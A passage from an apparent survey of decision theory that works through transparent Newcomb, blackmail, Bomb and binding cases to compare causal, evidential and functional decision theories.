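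Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, takes a statistician's approach, writing each problem as a set of equations, one for each variable. One variable is the decision theory a person follows, and another is the person's own model of the situation. The equations separate what people believe from how things are, a distinction he thinks decision theorists have often blurred. He then asks which theory a policymaker should teach a whole population to maximise its average payoff.

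In his equations for Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from a person's decision theory to the forecast, since the theory may show in her eye movements or brain activity. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching everyone CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability of a two-box forecast. If people's models are accurate, followers of CDT take both boxes and followers of EDT take one. The average payoff under CDT is then higher if

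Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

This threshold is the same as the one for r, the probability that the forecast follows the output of the agent's procedure. For a gene tester, Δ is zero, and a population following CDT earns $1,000 more per person. For a simulator that is right 99 percent of the time, Δ is 0.98, and a population following EDT earns $979,000 more per person.

Sjölander's calculation doesn't require supposing anything impossible, since a researcher could in principle teach CDT to some people and EDT to others and see whether the forecasts change. However, a causal decision theorist could accept all of his figures and still take both boxes, because he compares the effects of teaching different theories, while she is choosing an act after the forecast has been made. Sjölander also assumes that people act independently of one another, so his framework doesn't cover the Prisoner's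 Dilemma against a copy.

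## Calculating choices after the prediction has had a visible effect

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there before she chooses and no longer has to estimate what the Predictor did. CDT and EDT now recommend taking both boxes. FDT still recommends taking only one, even when she can see the million and nobody will remove it.

### The transparent Newcomb problem

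Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher. The Predictor puts $1,000,000 in the prize box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing that it was full. Otherwise it leaves the box empty. The other box holds $1,000 as usual, and the Predictor is right 99 percent of the time.

An agent who would take both boxes on seeing a full prize box will usually see an empty one. The forecast is then correct, although it concerns a situation that never arises. Her choice in front of an empty box has no effect on the forecast.

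The Predictor's rule for filling the prize box has to specify what the agent sees. Suppose the Predictor simply fills the box if it forecasts one-boxing. A contrary agent might take both boxes when the prize box is full and only the prize box when it is empty. Either forecast would then be false, so no Predictor could reliably forecast her choice.

If the agent sees that the box is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000 under both CDT and EDT. If she sees that it is empty, taking both is worth $1,000 and taking one is worth nothing, again under both theories. In the original problem, one-boxing was evidence that the opaque box was full, but here she can already see what is in the box, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

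Followers of CDT and EDT therefore take both boxes whatever they see. The Predictor can work this out, so 99 percent of them find the prize box empty. Their average payoff is

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

A follower of EDT who knows this would rather not look. If she wore a blindfold, and the Predictor knew that she would, she would face the original problem, take one box and average $990,000. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a similar case in which the experimenters will reveal the contents unless she pays them $1, and under EDT she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an agent should expect to be worse off for learning more. Isaacs and Levinstein are more forgiving, because the fee at least stops her later self from making a choice that she now regards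 as a mistake.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

In these calculations the agent took what she saw as given and looked for the best act. She could instead choose a policy, which fixes an act for each thing she might see, and judge it by the probabilities she had before she looked. There are four policies:

| If the prize box is full | If it is empty | Chance that it is full | Average payoff |
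|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | 1% | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 1% | $11,000 |

The best policy is to take one box when the prize box is full and both when it is empty. Followers of CDT and EDT end up with the policy in the last row, because they choose the better act in each situation separately.

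FDT reaches the best policy in a slightly different way. The graph now needs two output nodes, one for what the agent's procedure outputs when she sees a full box and one for when she sees an empty box. The prediction depends on the full-box output, and it determines what she sees and therefore which output controls her act. A CDT agent who sees a full box updates her probabilities on that observation, whereas an FDT agent uses it only to select the node to intervene on, without changing her probabilities.

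Let q be the probability she gives to taking both boxes if the prize box is empty. If her output for a full box is "one box", her expected payoff is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + q × $10

If it is "both boxes", her expected payoff is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + q × $990

Yudkowsky and Soares print a garbled amount for the second result, which should be $10,010, but the error doesn't affect their conclusion. The correct value of q is 1, since taking both boxes is better when the prize box is empty. The two payoffs are then $990,010 and $11,000, as in the table.

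When a follower of FDT sees a full box and considers taking both boxes, she mostly imagines an empty box. She is certain of what she sees, but she is asking what her procedure should output for this observation, and if it output "both boxes", she probably wouldn't be seeing a full box.

FDT's formula chooses one output at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their notes that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and that the difference seems to matter only in problems with several agents. Suppose an experimenter shows an agent a card marked 1 and her exact copy a card marked 2, and they win a prize if one presses the left button and the other presses the right. The policy "left for 1, right for 2" always wins. But if the agent chooses only her output for card 1, the better button depends on her output for card 2. If she thinks left and right are equally likely for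 card 2, she has no reason to prefer either button for card 1.

Updateless theories rank policies by the agent's earlier probabilities. Despite the name, their followers can use new evidence, because a policy can make their choice depend on what they learn. MacAskill objects, roughly, that they ignore evidence. Suppose I used to think that I preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but I have since tasted both and found that I prefer hummus. Avocado is the better choice by my earlier probabilities, yet obviously I should have the hummus. Abram Demski answered in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the policy "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "eat avocado regardless", even by my earlier probabilities, so an updateless agent orders the hummus.

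The two methods agree in the sandwich case because how I would respond to liking hummus doesn't affect whether I like it, or what happens to me if I like avocado instead. When this condition holds for every observation, the best policy consists of the best act for each one. The condition fails in the transparent Newcomb problem because how the agent would respond to a full box affects her chance of seeing one.

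It also fails in Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that leaving $1,000 beside a full box is the same decision as paying the driver after reaching the city. They note that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, and suspect that we are swayed by the vivid picture of dying in the desert, or by the thought of betraying someone who saved our life. A two-boxer could accept this second explanation and still be consistent. If she thinks she owes the driver the money, she has a reason to pay him that she doesn't have for leaving the $1,000.

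### Mechanical blackmail

The reasoning from the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent wants the Predictor to give her something, also applies when she wants someone to leave her alone. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent would pay. The program then sends the agent a letter with the demand.

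Once the letter has arrived, the agent loses $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing, so both CDT and EDT recommend paying. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly will foresee this and send the letter, so followers of both theories lose $1,000. FDT recommends refusing, and because the blackmailer foresees this too, she never sends the letter to a follower of FDT.

If the blackmailer were perfect, no one who would refuse could ever be holding the letter. Suppose instead that she always threatens people who would pay and mistakenly threatens a fraction e of those who would refuse. A policy of paying then costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs an average of

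e × $1,000,000

Refusing is better when e is below 0.001, or 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares use 0.09 percent, at which refusing costs $900 on average. They also write that FDT would recommend paying at an error rate of 0.011 percent. Refusing would cost only $110 at that rate, so they presumably meant 0.11 percent, at which it costs $1,100.

FDT therefore doesn't recommend refusing all blackmail. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens one refuser in a hundred, being a refuser costs $10,000 on average, and FDT recommends paying. A Predictor with the same error rate is easily accurate enough for FDT to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. FDT also recommends paying a blackmailer who threatens everybody without predicting their response, because being a refuser would not prevent the threat.

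The threshold for e is the ratio of the demand to the damage, so it varies widely between cases. The problem comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), where the victim is an AI system that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has read its code demands $100 million and threatens to release a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. With those figures, refusing is better even if the researcher mistakenly releases the virus against three refusers in five.

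In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that a blackmailer threatens to reveal something that would ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting who would refuse. You are certain that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then under functional decision theory (FDT) you should refuse only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz thinks that refusing would be insane however reliable the blackmailer is. FDT's reason for refusing is that people who refuse seldom receive such threats, but he replies that "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table" once you have received one.

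He concedes that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts. He also describes a way to resist blackmail without FDT. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in would also refuse under CDT, and blackmailers who could see this would leave her alone. But she refuses because she has different preferences, so this approach doesn't help an agent who cares only about the money.

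### XOR blackmail

CDT and EDT give the same advice in both of these problems. They come apart when the message depends on the forecast but the harm does not. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible Predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these statements is true:

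- There are no termites, and she would pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she would not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. The case is called XOR blackmail after "exclusive or", the logical operation that requires exactly one of two statements to be true. There are four possibilities:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 |
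| She would refuse | No letter; she loses nothing | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000,000 |

Once the letter arrives, an EDT agent reasons that if she pays, there are no termites and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. But the columns of the table show that she has termites exactly as often as she would if she refused. Her willingness to pay costs her $1,000 whenever the house has no termites and doesn't reduce her loss when it does.

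If the chance of termites is 1 percent, people who would pay lose an average of $10,990, and people who would refuse lose an average of $10,000. The difference is larger in the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, in which a trading system faces a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter's sender asks for $100 million. A system that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

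CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, for different reasons. Suppose the house has termites, the letter has come, and someone asks the agent what would have happened if she had paid. A CDT agent answers that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. She is imagining that an infallible Predictor made a mistake. An FDT agent answers that she would have had termites but no letter. Neither thinks that paying could have got rid of the termites.

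The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here. Even if the agent knows everything about her own inclinations, paying is still good news, because the Predictor's rule ties her response to the state of the house whenever a letter arrives. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she refuses only if she is already certain that she will refuse, in which case EDT assigns no value to paying.

Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse, as a defender of EDT could point out. This is only because the Predictor sends the letter to payers with sound houses and to refusers with termites. Comparing only the people who got letters leaves out all the refusers whose houses were sound.

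### Paying to dilute bad news

David Lewis accused followers of EDT of "managing the news", acting to receive good news when they should be trying to bring about good results. Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it, since FDT also recommends taking one box and its followers aren't trying to manage the news. They regard XOR blackmail as better evidence, but it still relies on an exotic Predictor, whereas their own main example needs only someone who can foresee his own behaviour.

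John's captors toss a fair coin. They will release him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he sees a light in each of two rounds. The light is red with 90 percent probability if the coin landed tails and with 10 percent probability if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will also be red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he would make the same choice every time he saw red, and he now sees a red light.

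Paying can't change how the coin landed. To see why EDT recommends it anyway, take the version for which Isaacs and Levinstein give full calculations. One of the two lights is dim and the other is bright, in random order, and John sees a dim red one. Imagine 2,000 people who always pay on seeing red and 2,000 who never do, with the coin landing tails for exactly half of each group. The table gives the average number who see a dim red light:

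| | Coin landed heads | Coin landed tails | Share of these who face torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Always pay | 145 | 945 | 86.7% |

Paying to rig the device produces 45 extra sightings of a dim red light among the people who will go free and 45 among those who will be tortured. A red light is therefore slightly weaker evidence of torture for someone who pays, lowering the probability by 3.3 percentage points. If John follows EDT and would give more than about $60 to avoid torture, this drop is enough to make him pay. But the captors torture 1,000 payers and 1,000 non-payers, so paying weakens the evidence without reducing the number of people tortured.

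CDT and FDT both tell John to keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein add that defenders of EDT often point out that one-boxers end up richer. Here, they say, the same kind of comparison counts against EDT, because people who pay suffer just as often as those who don't and end up poorer.

One light is dim and the other bright in order to block a reply based on a minority view. On that view, John should learn from seeing a red light only that he sees red at some point, and nothing about how often. If both lights looked alike, he would then put his chance of torture at about 84 percent whether he paid or not, and EDT would permit him to keep his money. Because the lights differ in brightness, he never has the same experience twice, so the reply fails. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that EDT might recommend a different choice if it also required a choice to look best once the agent is sure of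 making it. They reject that requirement, partly because it sometimes rules out every option.

A defender of EDT could also switch to choosing policies. Before John sees any light, a policy of paying gives him no evidence about the coin, so he would choose to keep his money. For the same reason, an agent who chose her policy before the Predictor's letter arrived would refuse to pay. This revised EDT avoids both objections. But it also recommends leaving the $1,000 beside a full box and refusing the mechanical blackmailer, so it faces the same main objection as FDT.

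### Bomb

MacAskill presents that objection with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free, but it may contain a bomb, in which case taking it will burn her slowly to death. A Predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict her choice and put a bomb in Left if and only if it forecast that she would take Right. It makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent finds a note from the Predictor saying that it forecast Right and that the bomb is in Left. She is happy with her life, she is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

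CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars, being someone who would take Left costs an average of

D / 10²⁴

and being someone who would take Right costs almost exactly $100. Left is better unless D is more than $10²⁶. Even if she would give a trillion dollars to avoid burning, the risk is worth only a trillionth of a dollar. Bomb has the same structure as mechanical blackmail, with $100 as the demand, burning as the damage and a far lower error rate.

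MacAskill argues that FDT's recommendation in Bomb violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a rule he thinks any decision theory should follow. The rule says that an agent who is certain of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome. The agent in Bomb knows which box will cost her $100 and which will burn her to death. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation here much less plausible than the worst recommendation that CDT or EDT ever makes.

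One reader asked in the comments what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, she will take Left, and the Predictor will leave Left empty. A real agent who finds a bomb there can conclude that the Predictor has made a mistake, and she may take Right, since the Predictor never considered what she would do on seeing a bomb. FDT and CDT then agree. They disagree only if the Predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), an essay on a forum where FDT has many supporters, restates the case with that forecast. It also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up.

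If the Predictor shows the bomb to a conscious simulation, the agent may be that simulation. Neal used this possibility to argue that followers of CDT should take one box from a nearly perfect Predictor. In Bomb, its implications depend on which box the agent expects to take. Suppose she cares about the real agent. If she is sure that she would take Right, the simulated agent and the real one both see a bomb. She could easily be either, so she shouldn't risk burning to save $100. If she is sure that she would take Left, the real agent almost never sees a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation, and CDT also recommends Left. If she cares only about herself, she should take Right whichever box she expects to take, because as the simulation she has nothing to gain from taking Left.

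Demski defends Left without relying on simulation. He argues that a decision problem should include some account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a choice by the probabilities in that account. The description of Bomb implies that someone who would take Left has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of facing the bomb. If she does face it and complains, Demski compares her to a gambler who took a bet at those odds, lost, and now says the bet was foolish.

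The comparison is imperfect because the gambler has already lost his money, whereas the agent in Bomb can still save herself for $100. It would be closer if the gambler could see how the dice had landed before deciding whether to pay. A supporter of FDT will answer that bets like this are available only to people who would pay. That is a good reason to want to be such a person, but MacAskill would ask why it is also a reason to take Left after seeing the bomb.

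The case for Left depends heavily on the error rate, and nobody could be as sure of that rate as the story requires. Suppose the agent initially thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the Predictor was a fraud who placed bombs by tossing a coin. The policy of taking Left would then carry a 1 in 20,000 risk of burning to death, and FDT would recommend Right if she would pay more than about $2 million to avoid that death. FDT can therefore give the answer most people want if the agent has a little ordinary doubt. The disagreement remains for an agent without such doubt, and MacAskill is entitled to stipulate one.

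### What each side has to accept

Someone who judges acts by what she has already seen must accept that accurate forecasters will often leave her worse off, and that she can foresee this. She will usually find the prize box empty, and she will pay blackmailers who would have left her alone if she were the kind of person who refuses. MacAskill accepts this and proposes using CDT to assess acts and people separately. On this view, it can be right to be the kind of person who refuses blackmail, even though someone who has received a blackmail letter should pay.

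Someone who judges policies must accept acts that leave her worse off in the only situation she will ever be in. When a follower of FDT refuses the mechanical blackmailer and loses $1,000,000, she doesn't benefit from the occasions on which the blackmailer would have left her alone, and she knows that none of them happened. The essay on commitment theory is unusually frank about this. Its agent sees the bomb, works out that she would earlier have chosen to be someone who takes Left, weeps, reaches for Right, and finally takes Left and burns. The essay treats her act as loyalty to her past self, who would have wanted to bind her to it, and doesn't insist that the choice is rational.

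She must also decide which earlier standpoint to calculate from. Before the Predictor examined her, a bomb was unlikely and Left seemed to leave her $100 better off. Once she has seen the bomb, Left means certain death. FDT's supporters keep using the earlier probabilities because the Predictor's forecast depended on how she would respond to the bomb. Their critics reply that she now knows what the Predictor forecast.

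## Changing one's disposition before the prediction

Suppose the agent hears about Newcomb's problem the day before the Predictor examines her, and can fix her choice that same day. Yudkowsky imagines people who have evolved the ability to keep a resolution, such as sticking to a diet, without second thoughts. Philosophers call this binding. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend that she bind herself to take one box. CDT does so because the Predictor has not examined her yet, so her resolution will help cause its prediction.

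Under CDT, binding is worth the difference between what one-boxers and two-boxers can expect. If the Predictor's accuracy is p, that comes to

(2p − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Committing to one box before the prediction raises the expected payoff by $979,000 if the predictor is 99 percent accurate and by $799,000 if it is 90 percent accurate. The gain falls to zero at 50.05 percent, the accuracy above which EDT recommends taking one box. Before the prediction, CDT therefore gives the same advice that EDT gives in front of the boxes. At 99 percent accuracy, a follower of CDT should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for a lock that stops her from taking the visible $1,000.

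The formula assumes that the forecast depends on the disposition she adopts. If the Predictor tests for a gene instead, binding herself to one box costs her $1,000 without changing the forecast. Similarly, a follower of CDT has no reason to bind herself to avoid gum in the case of chewing gum and throat abscesses. Nozick had challenged one-boxers to name a difference between Newcomb's problem and such cases. Yudkowsky answers that a follower of CDT would bind herself in advance in Newcomb's problem but not in the others. The difference is real, but a causal decision theorist can reply that it only affects what the agent should do the day before.

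### Before and after the forecast

The Predictor examines a computer program at seven o'clock, and the program chooses at eight. The program follows CDT and can rewrite its own code. If it learns about the game at six, it can add a line that makes it take one box, and the Predictor will find that line at seven. If it learns about the game at half past seven, the opaque box is already full or empty, and the new line would only cost it $1,000. The program therefore keeps its code and takes both boxes. A good Predictor could work this out at seven, and has probably left the box empty.

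| | Learns of the game at 6:00 | Learns of the game at 7:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the rewrite under CDT | $979,000 | −$1,000 |
| What the program does | Rewrites itself and takes one box | Keeps its code and takes both |
| Average payoff | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A careful program would also make an exception for Predictors that examined it before it changed its code. Suppose that at six it expects two games, one with a Predictor that examined it at five and one with a Predictor that will examine it at seven. Under CDT, one-boxing in the game with the five o'clock Predictor would waste $1,000. The program therefore rewrites itself to take one box only if the prediction is based on an examination after six. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a successor of this kind, for which the moment when CDT wrote its code has "magical significance".

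If the five o'clock Predictor was good enough to foresee the rewrite, it also foresaw the exception. The program then averages $11,000 from that game and $990,000 from the other, for a total of $1,001,000. A program that always took one box would average $1,980,000. The same cut-off applies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the rewritten program cooperates with copies made after six and defects against earlier copies, because the rewrite couldn't affect those.

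Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, imagines a Predictor that makes its prediction before the agent is born. Nothing she does can affect that prediction, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes even if she can bind herself whenever she likes.

### Gloria, who needs no warning

Yudkowsky describes an agent called Gloria who does well even without advance notice of the problem. She works out how well people with each disposition do on average in the problem she faces, adopts the best disposition, and acts on it. If the Predictor is 90 percent accurate, people disposed to take both boxes average $101,000 and people disposed to take only one box average $900,000, so she takes one box. She would reason this way whenever she learned of the problem, so a Predictor that examined her last week would already have identified her as a one-boxer.

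A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) earns as much as Gloria if she learns of the game before the prediction and can commit herself for free. Gloria earns more if the CDT follower learns of the game after the prediction or has to pay to commit herself.

Yudkowsky defines Gloria as an agent who knows exactly how a decision-determined problem works and picks the disposition with the best expected payoff, so unsurprisingly nobody outperforms her on such problems. He doesn't claim at this point that she is rational. The definition doesn't include a way to work out the payoffs when it is unclear what depends on her disposition. Yudkowsky tried to fill that gap with timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of FDT.

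Yudkowsky imagines Reena, an agent who follows CDT and always keeps her resolutions. She expects to face Newcomb-like problems but doesn't know which ones, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in her place. Yudkowsky concludes that Reena turns herself wholly into Gloria. This goes further than CDT allows, because CDT gives Reena a reason to imitate Gloria with every Predictor that hasn't yet examined her, but also a reason to make an exception for any that already has.

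### Wishing for a different procedure

Yudkowsky calls a decision procedure reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. CDT is reflectively inconsistent at six o'clock, when the program that follows it writes a replacement. Doing worse than other people does not by itself make an agent's decision procedure reflectively inconsistent. Someone with the gene for throat abscesses may wish for different genes, but a different decision procedure would not help her.

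EDT has the same trouble in a case Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Researchers give each subject one of two sodas at random. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it later receives $1,000,000. The other produces an unconscious desire for vanilla, and its drinkers don't receive the $1,000,000. Subjects then choose an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla get $1,000. In the past, 90 percent of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

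With the ice cream in front of her, a follower of EDT values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. But before she drinks the soda, binding herself to a flavour would be no evidence about which soda she will get, so she would prefer to bind herself to vanilla and collect the extra $1,000.

An agent can have good reason to replace a sound decision procedure. In the earlier example, a daughter will die unless her parent chooses a box alphabetically. If the parent could rewrite her own code, she should make herself choose alphabetically on that occasion, but this wouldn't make alphabetical order a sensible basis for decisions. An agent can also be reflectively consistent merely because she values her way of reasoning so highly that no reward would persuade her to change it. Yudkowsky therefore counts reflective inconsistency against a procedure only when the problem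 that produces it is fair.

A causal decision theorist can add that her preferences never change. On both days she would rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000. The day before, a resolution to take one box also causes the Predictor to fill it, and by the next day it is too late for that. Yudkowsky compares her to a player in a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen, in which Row moves first:

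| | Column holds back | Column takes advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts Column | Row 4, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 4 |
| Row plays safe | Row 3, Column 1 | Row 2, Column 2 |

Column does better by taking advantage, whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and plays safe, so each gets 2. If Column could give up 0.2 to visibly remove her option of taking advantage, Row would trust her and she would end up with 2.8. She would do this to change what Row does, not because she expects her own preferences to change.

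Yudkowsky replies that Newcomb's Predictor predicts people's choices equally well whether they decided last week or a moment ago. One-boxers do equally well whenever they decide, so an agent who cares only about outcomes should not need to pay to decide early. The causal decision theorist will object that only an early decision helps cause the million to be there. Yudkowsky admits that his argument is a thinly disguised version of the original disagreement.

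### Judging acts by dispositions

Some philosophers have argued that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition to have. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared two kinds of people who meet in Prisoner's Dilemmas. Straightforward maximisers always do what is best for themselves at the time. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate, and defect against everyone else. Gauthier described people as translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

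Suppose each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. A lone defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. Half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers. Two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate 80 percent of the time. A constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one wrongly trusts him 20 percent of the time, and he exploits her. Otherwise both players defect. Constrained maximisers then average $1.30 a meeting and straightforward maximisers $1.20. If constrained maximisers wrongly trusted straightforward ones 40 percent of the time, they would average $1.20 and straightforward maximisers $1.40.

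A follower of CDT who could choose her disposition would become a constrained maximiser if people were easy enough to read. Once she met someone who was about to cooperate, though, CDT would recommend defecting. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when another act would leave her better off.

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher finds important problems in Gauthier's formulation and develops another. A disposition-based theory has to specify the time from which to compare dispositions, which Fisher calls the critical point. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better if we compare the dispositions by their effects from before the Predictor's examination onwards, but two-boxing is better if we start after the forecast.

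Fisher thinks intuitions about particular cases give no strong reason to prefer his theory to CDT. He prefers his own theory because he thinks it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality. A causal decision theorist could agree that we often use the idea to assess people's dispositions and still want a separate answer about what to do in front of the boxes.

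### Spohn's causal argument for one box

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that CDT itself recommends taking one box. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to feel that two-boxers were being self-pitying when they complained that the Predictor rewards irrationality.

His argument separates a decision, which is a state of mind, from the act it causes. The usual causal graph for CDT includes the agent's act, which has no effect on the forecast, but leaves out her decision. If we add the decision, and she made it before the Predictor examined her, it is an ordinary cause of both the forecast and the act, so CDT recommends deciding to take one box.

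Spohn illustrates this with a variation on the smoking lesion problem, in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, whether or not the person smokes. He thinks a rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

The argument suits the toxin puzzle, since the billionaire asks for a decision by midnight. Spohn holds that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so the next day you drink the toxin without another thought. The argument suits Newcomb's problem less well, because the agent may first hear of the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, just as you believed that there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked you. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

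The comparison with belief doesn't remove the difficulty. Someone who notices an old belief can check it and give it up. If an agent can likewise give up an old commitment to taking one box, CDT recommends that she take both. If she can't, she has nothing left to decide and is only finding out what she will do. Poellinger's reply to Spohn, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal model.

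### Can the lack of binding excuse a theory?

If agents do badly only because they can't bind themselves, perhaps their decision theory is not to blame. This idea comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003). Meacham discusses one of their puzzles, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers Eve the pieces faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10.

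Taking any given piece of the apple makes Eve slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that rationality imposes no standards on a sequence of choices beyond those it imposes on each choice.

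Meacham calls the general principle behind this defence the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects the principle. An agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem, and her success in that problem doesn't excuse the theory's bad advice in the original one.

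In one example, a man who follows CDT is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. He is tired and thirsty, either city is an hour away, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside in five hours. Each step towards a city makes him more confident that Death will be there, so he keeps turning back. Following CDT makes him waste four miserable hours in the desert before he hurries to the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would walk straight to one of the cities, but he can't.

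Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that we shouldn't blame a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But he points out that other theories can avoid these results. One is what he calls committal decision theory, under which an agent does whatever she would have bound herself to do. She ranks complete strategies, each of which fixes an act for every decision problem, by

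Σ P₀(s : strategy) × u₀(s)

P₀ and u₀ are the probabilities and values she started with. The colon stands for a supposition that can be evidential or causal, so the theory has two versions. Like Gloria, she needs no willpower or earlier resolution, because the theory applies directly to the act she is considering.

This theory also has awkward results. Meacham mentions an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going. The causal version still recommends taking both boxes when the Predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, because the agent's strategy could not have affected the forecast.

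### Is the later act a rational choice?

Most of these theories assume that if it is good to be bound to an act, it is rational to choose that act when the time comes. Schwarz denies this in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. When he taught the problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers were following EDT. Many of the one-boxers argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there, and agreed that this reasoning also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent.

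Schwarz agrees that an agent who knows about the problem in advance, and can bind herself to taking one box, should do so. She will then take one box, but he thinks she will not decide to, because binding has in effect turned her later self into an automaton carrying out a plan. In his view, a rational agent might therefore end up one-boxing, although nobody can rationally decide to one-box.

Whether this is right depends on how the agent changes herself. If she locks away the visible $1,000, she has nothing to decide the next day, and Schwarz's description fits. If she makes herself into someone who reasons as Gloria does, she will deliberate in front of the boxes and choose one of them, so calling her an automaton would be misleading. But profiting from the change doesn't show that her new reasoning is correct, as the example of the parent who makes herself choose alphabetically illustrates.

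If she merely resolves to take one box and remains free to change her mind, CDT gives her no reason to keep her resolution. If she can foresee this the day before, she may be unable to form the resolution, as in Kavka's toxin puzzle.

Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can carry out a plan even when it conflicts with her present preferences. Some are meant to show that it can be rational not to reconsider the plan. These could help an agent who arrives with her mind made up, but not one who hears about the boxes only after the prediction. Others are based on evaluating methods of deliberation instead of acts, and imply that it is rational to act on a beneficial method. These are close to Gauthier's step, and need some way to exclude methods that are beneficial only because somebody rewards their use.

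An agent could also bind herself now to take one box in any Newcomb problem she might meet, a proposal that Schwarz attributes to Spohn. Schwarz sees FDT, Fisher's theory and Meacham's as generalisations of this proposal, in which the agent deliberately chooses the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose, rather than acting blindly. He doubts that we can know in advance whether binding herself would benefit the agent, since she might instead meet a Predictor who rewards people for being two-boxers.

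### FDT as a theory of commitment

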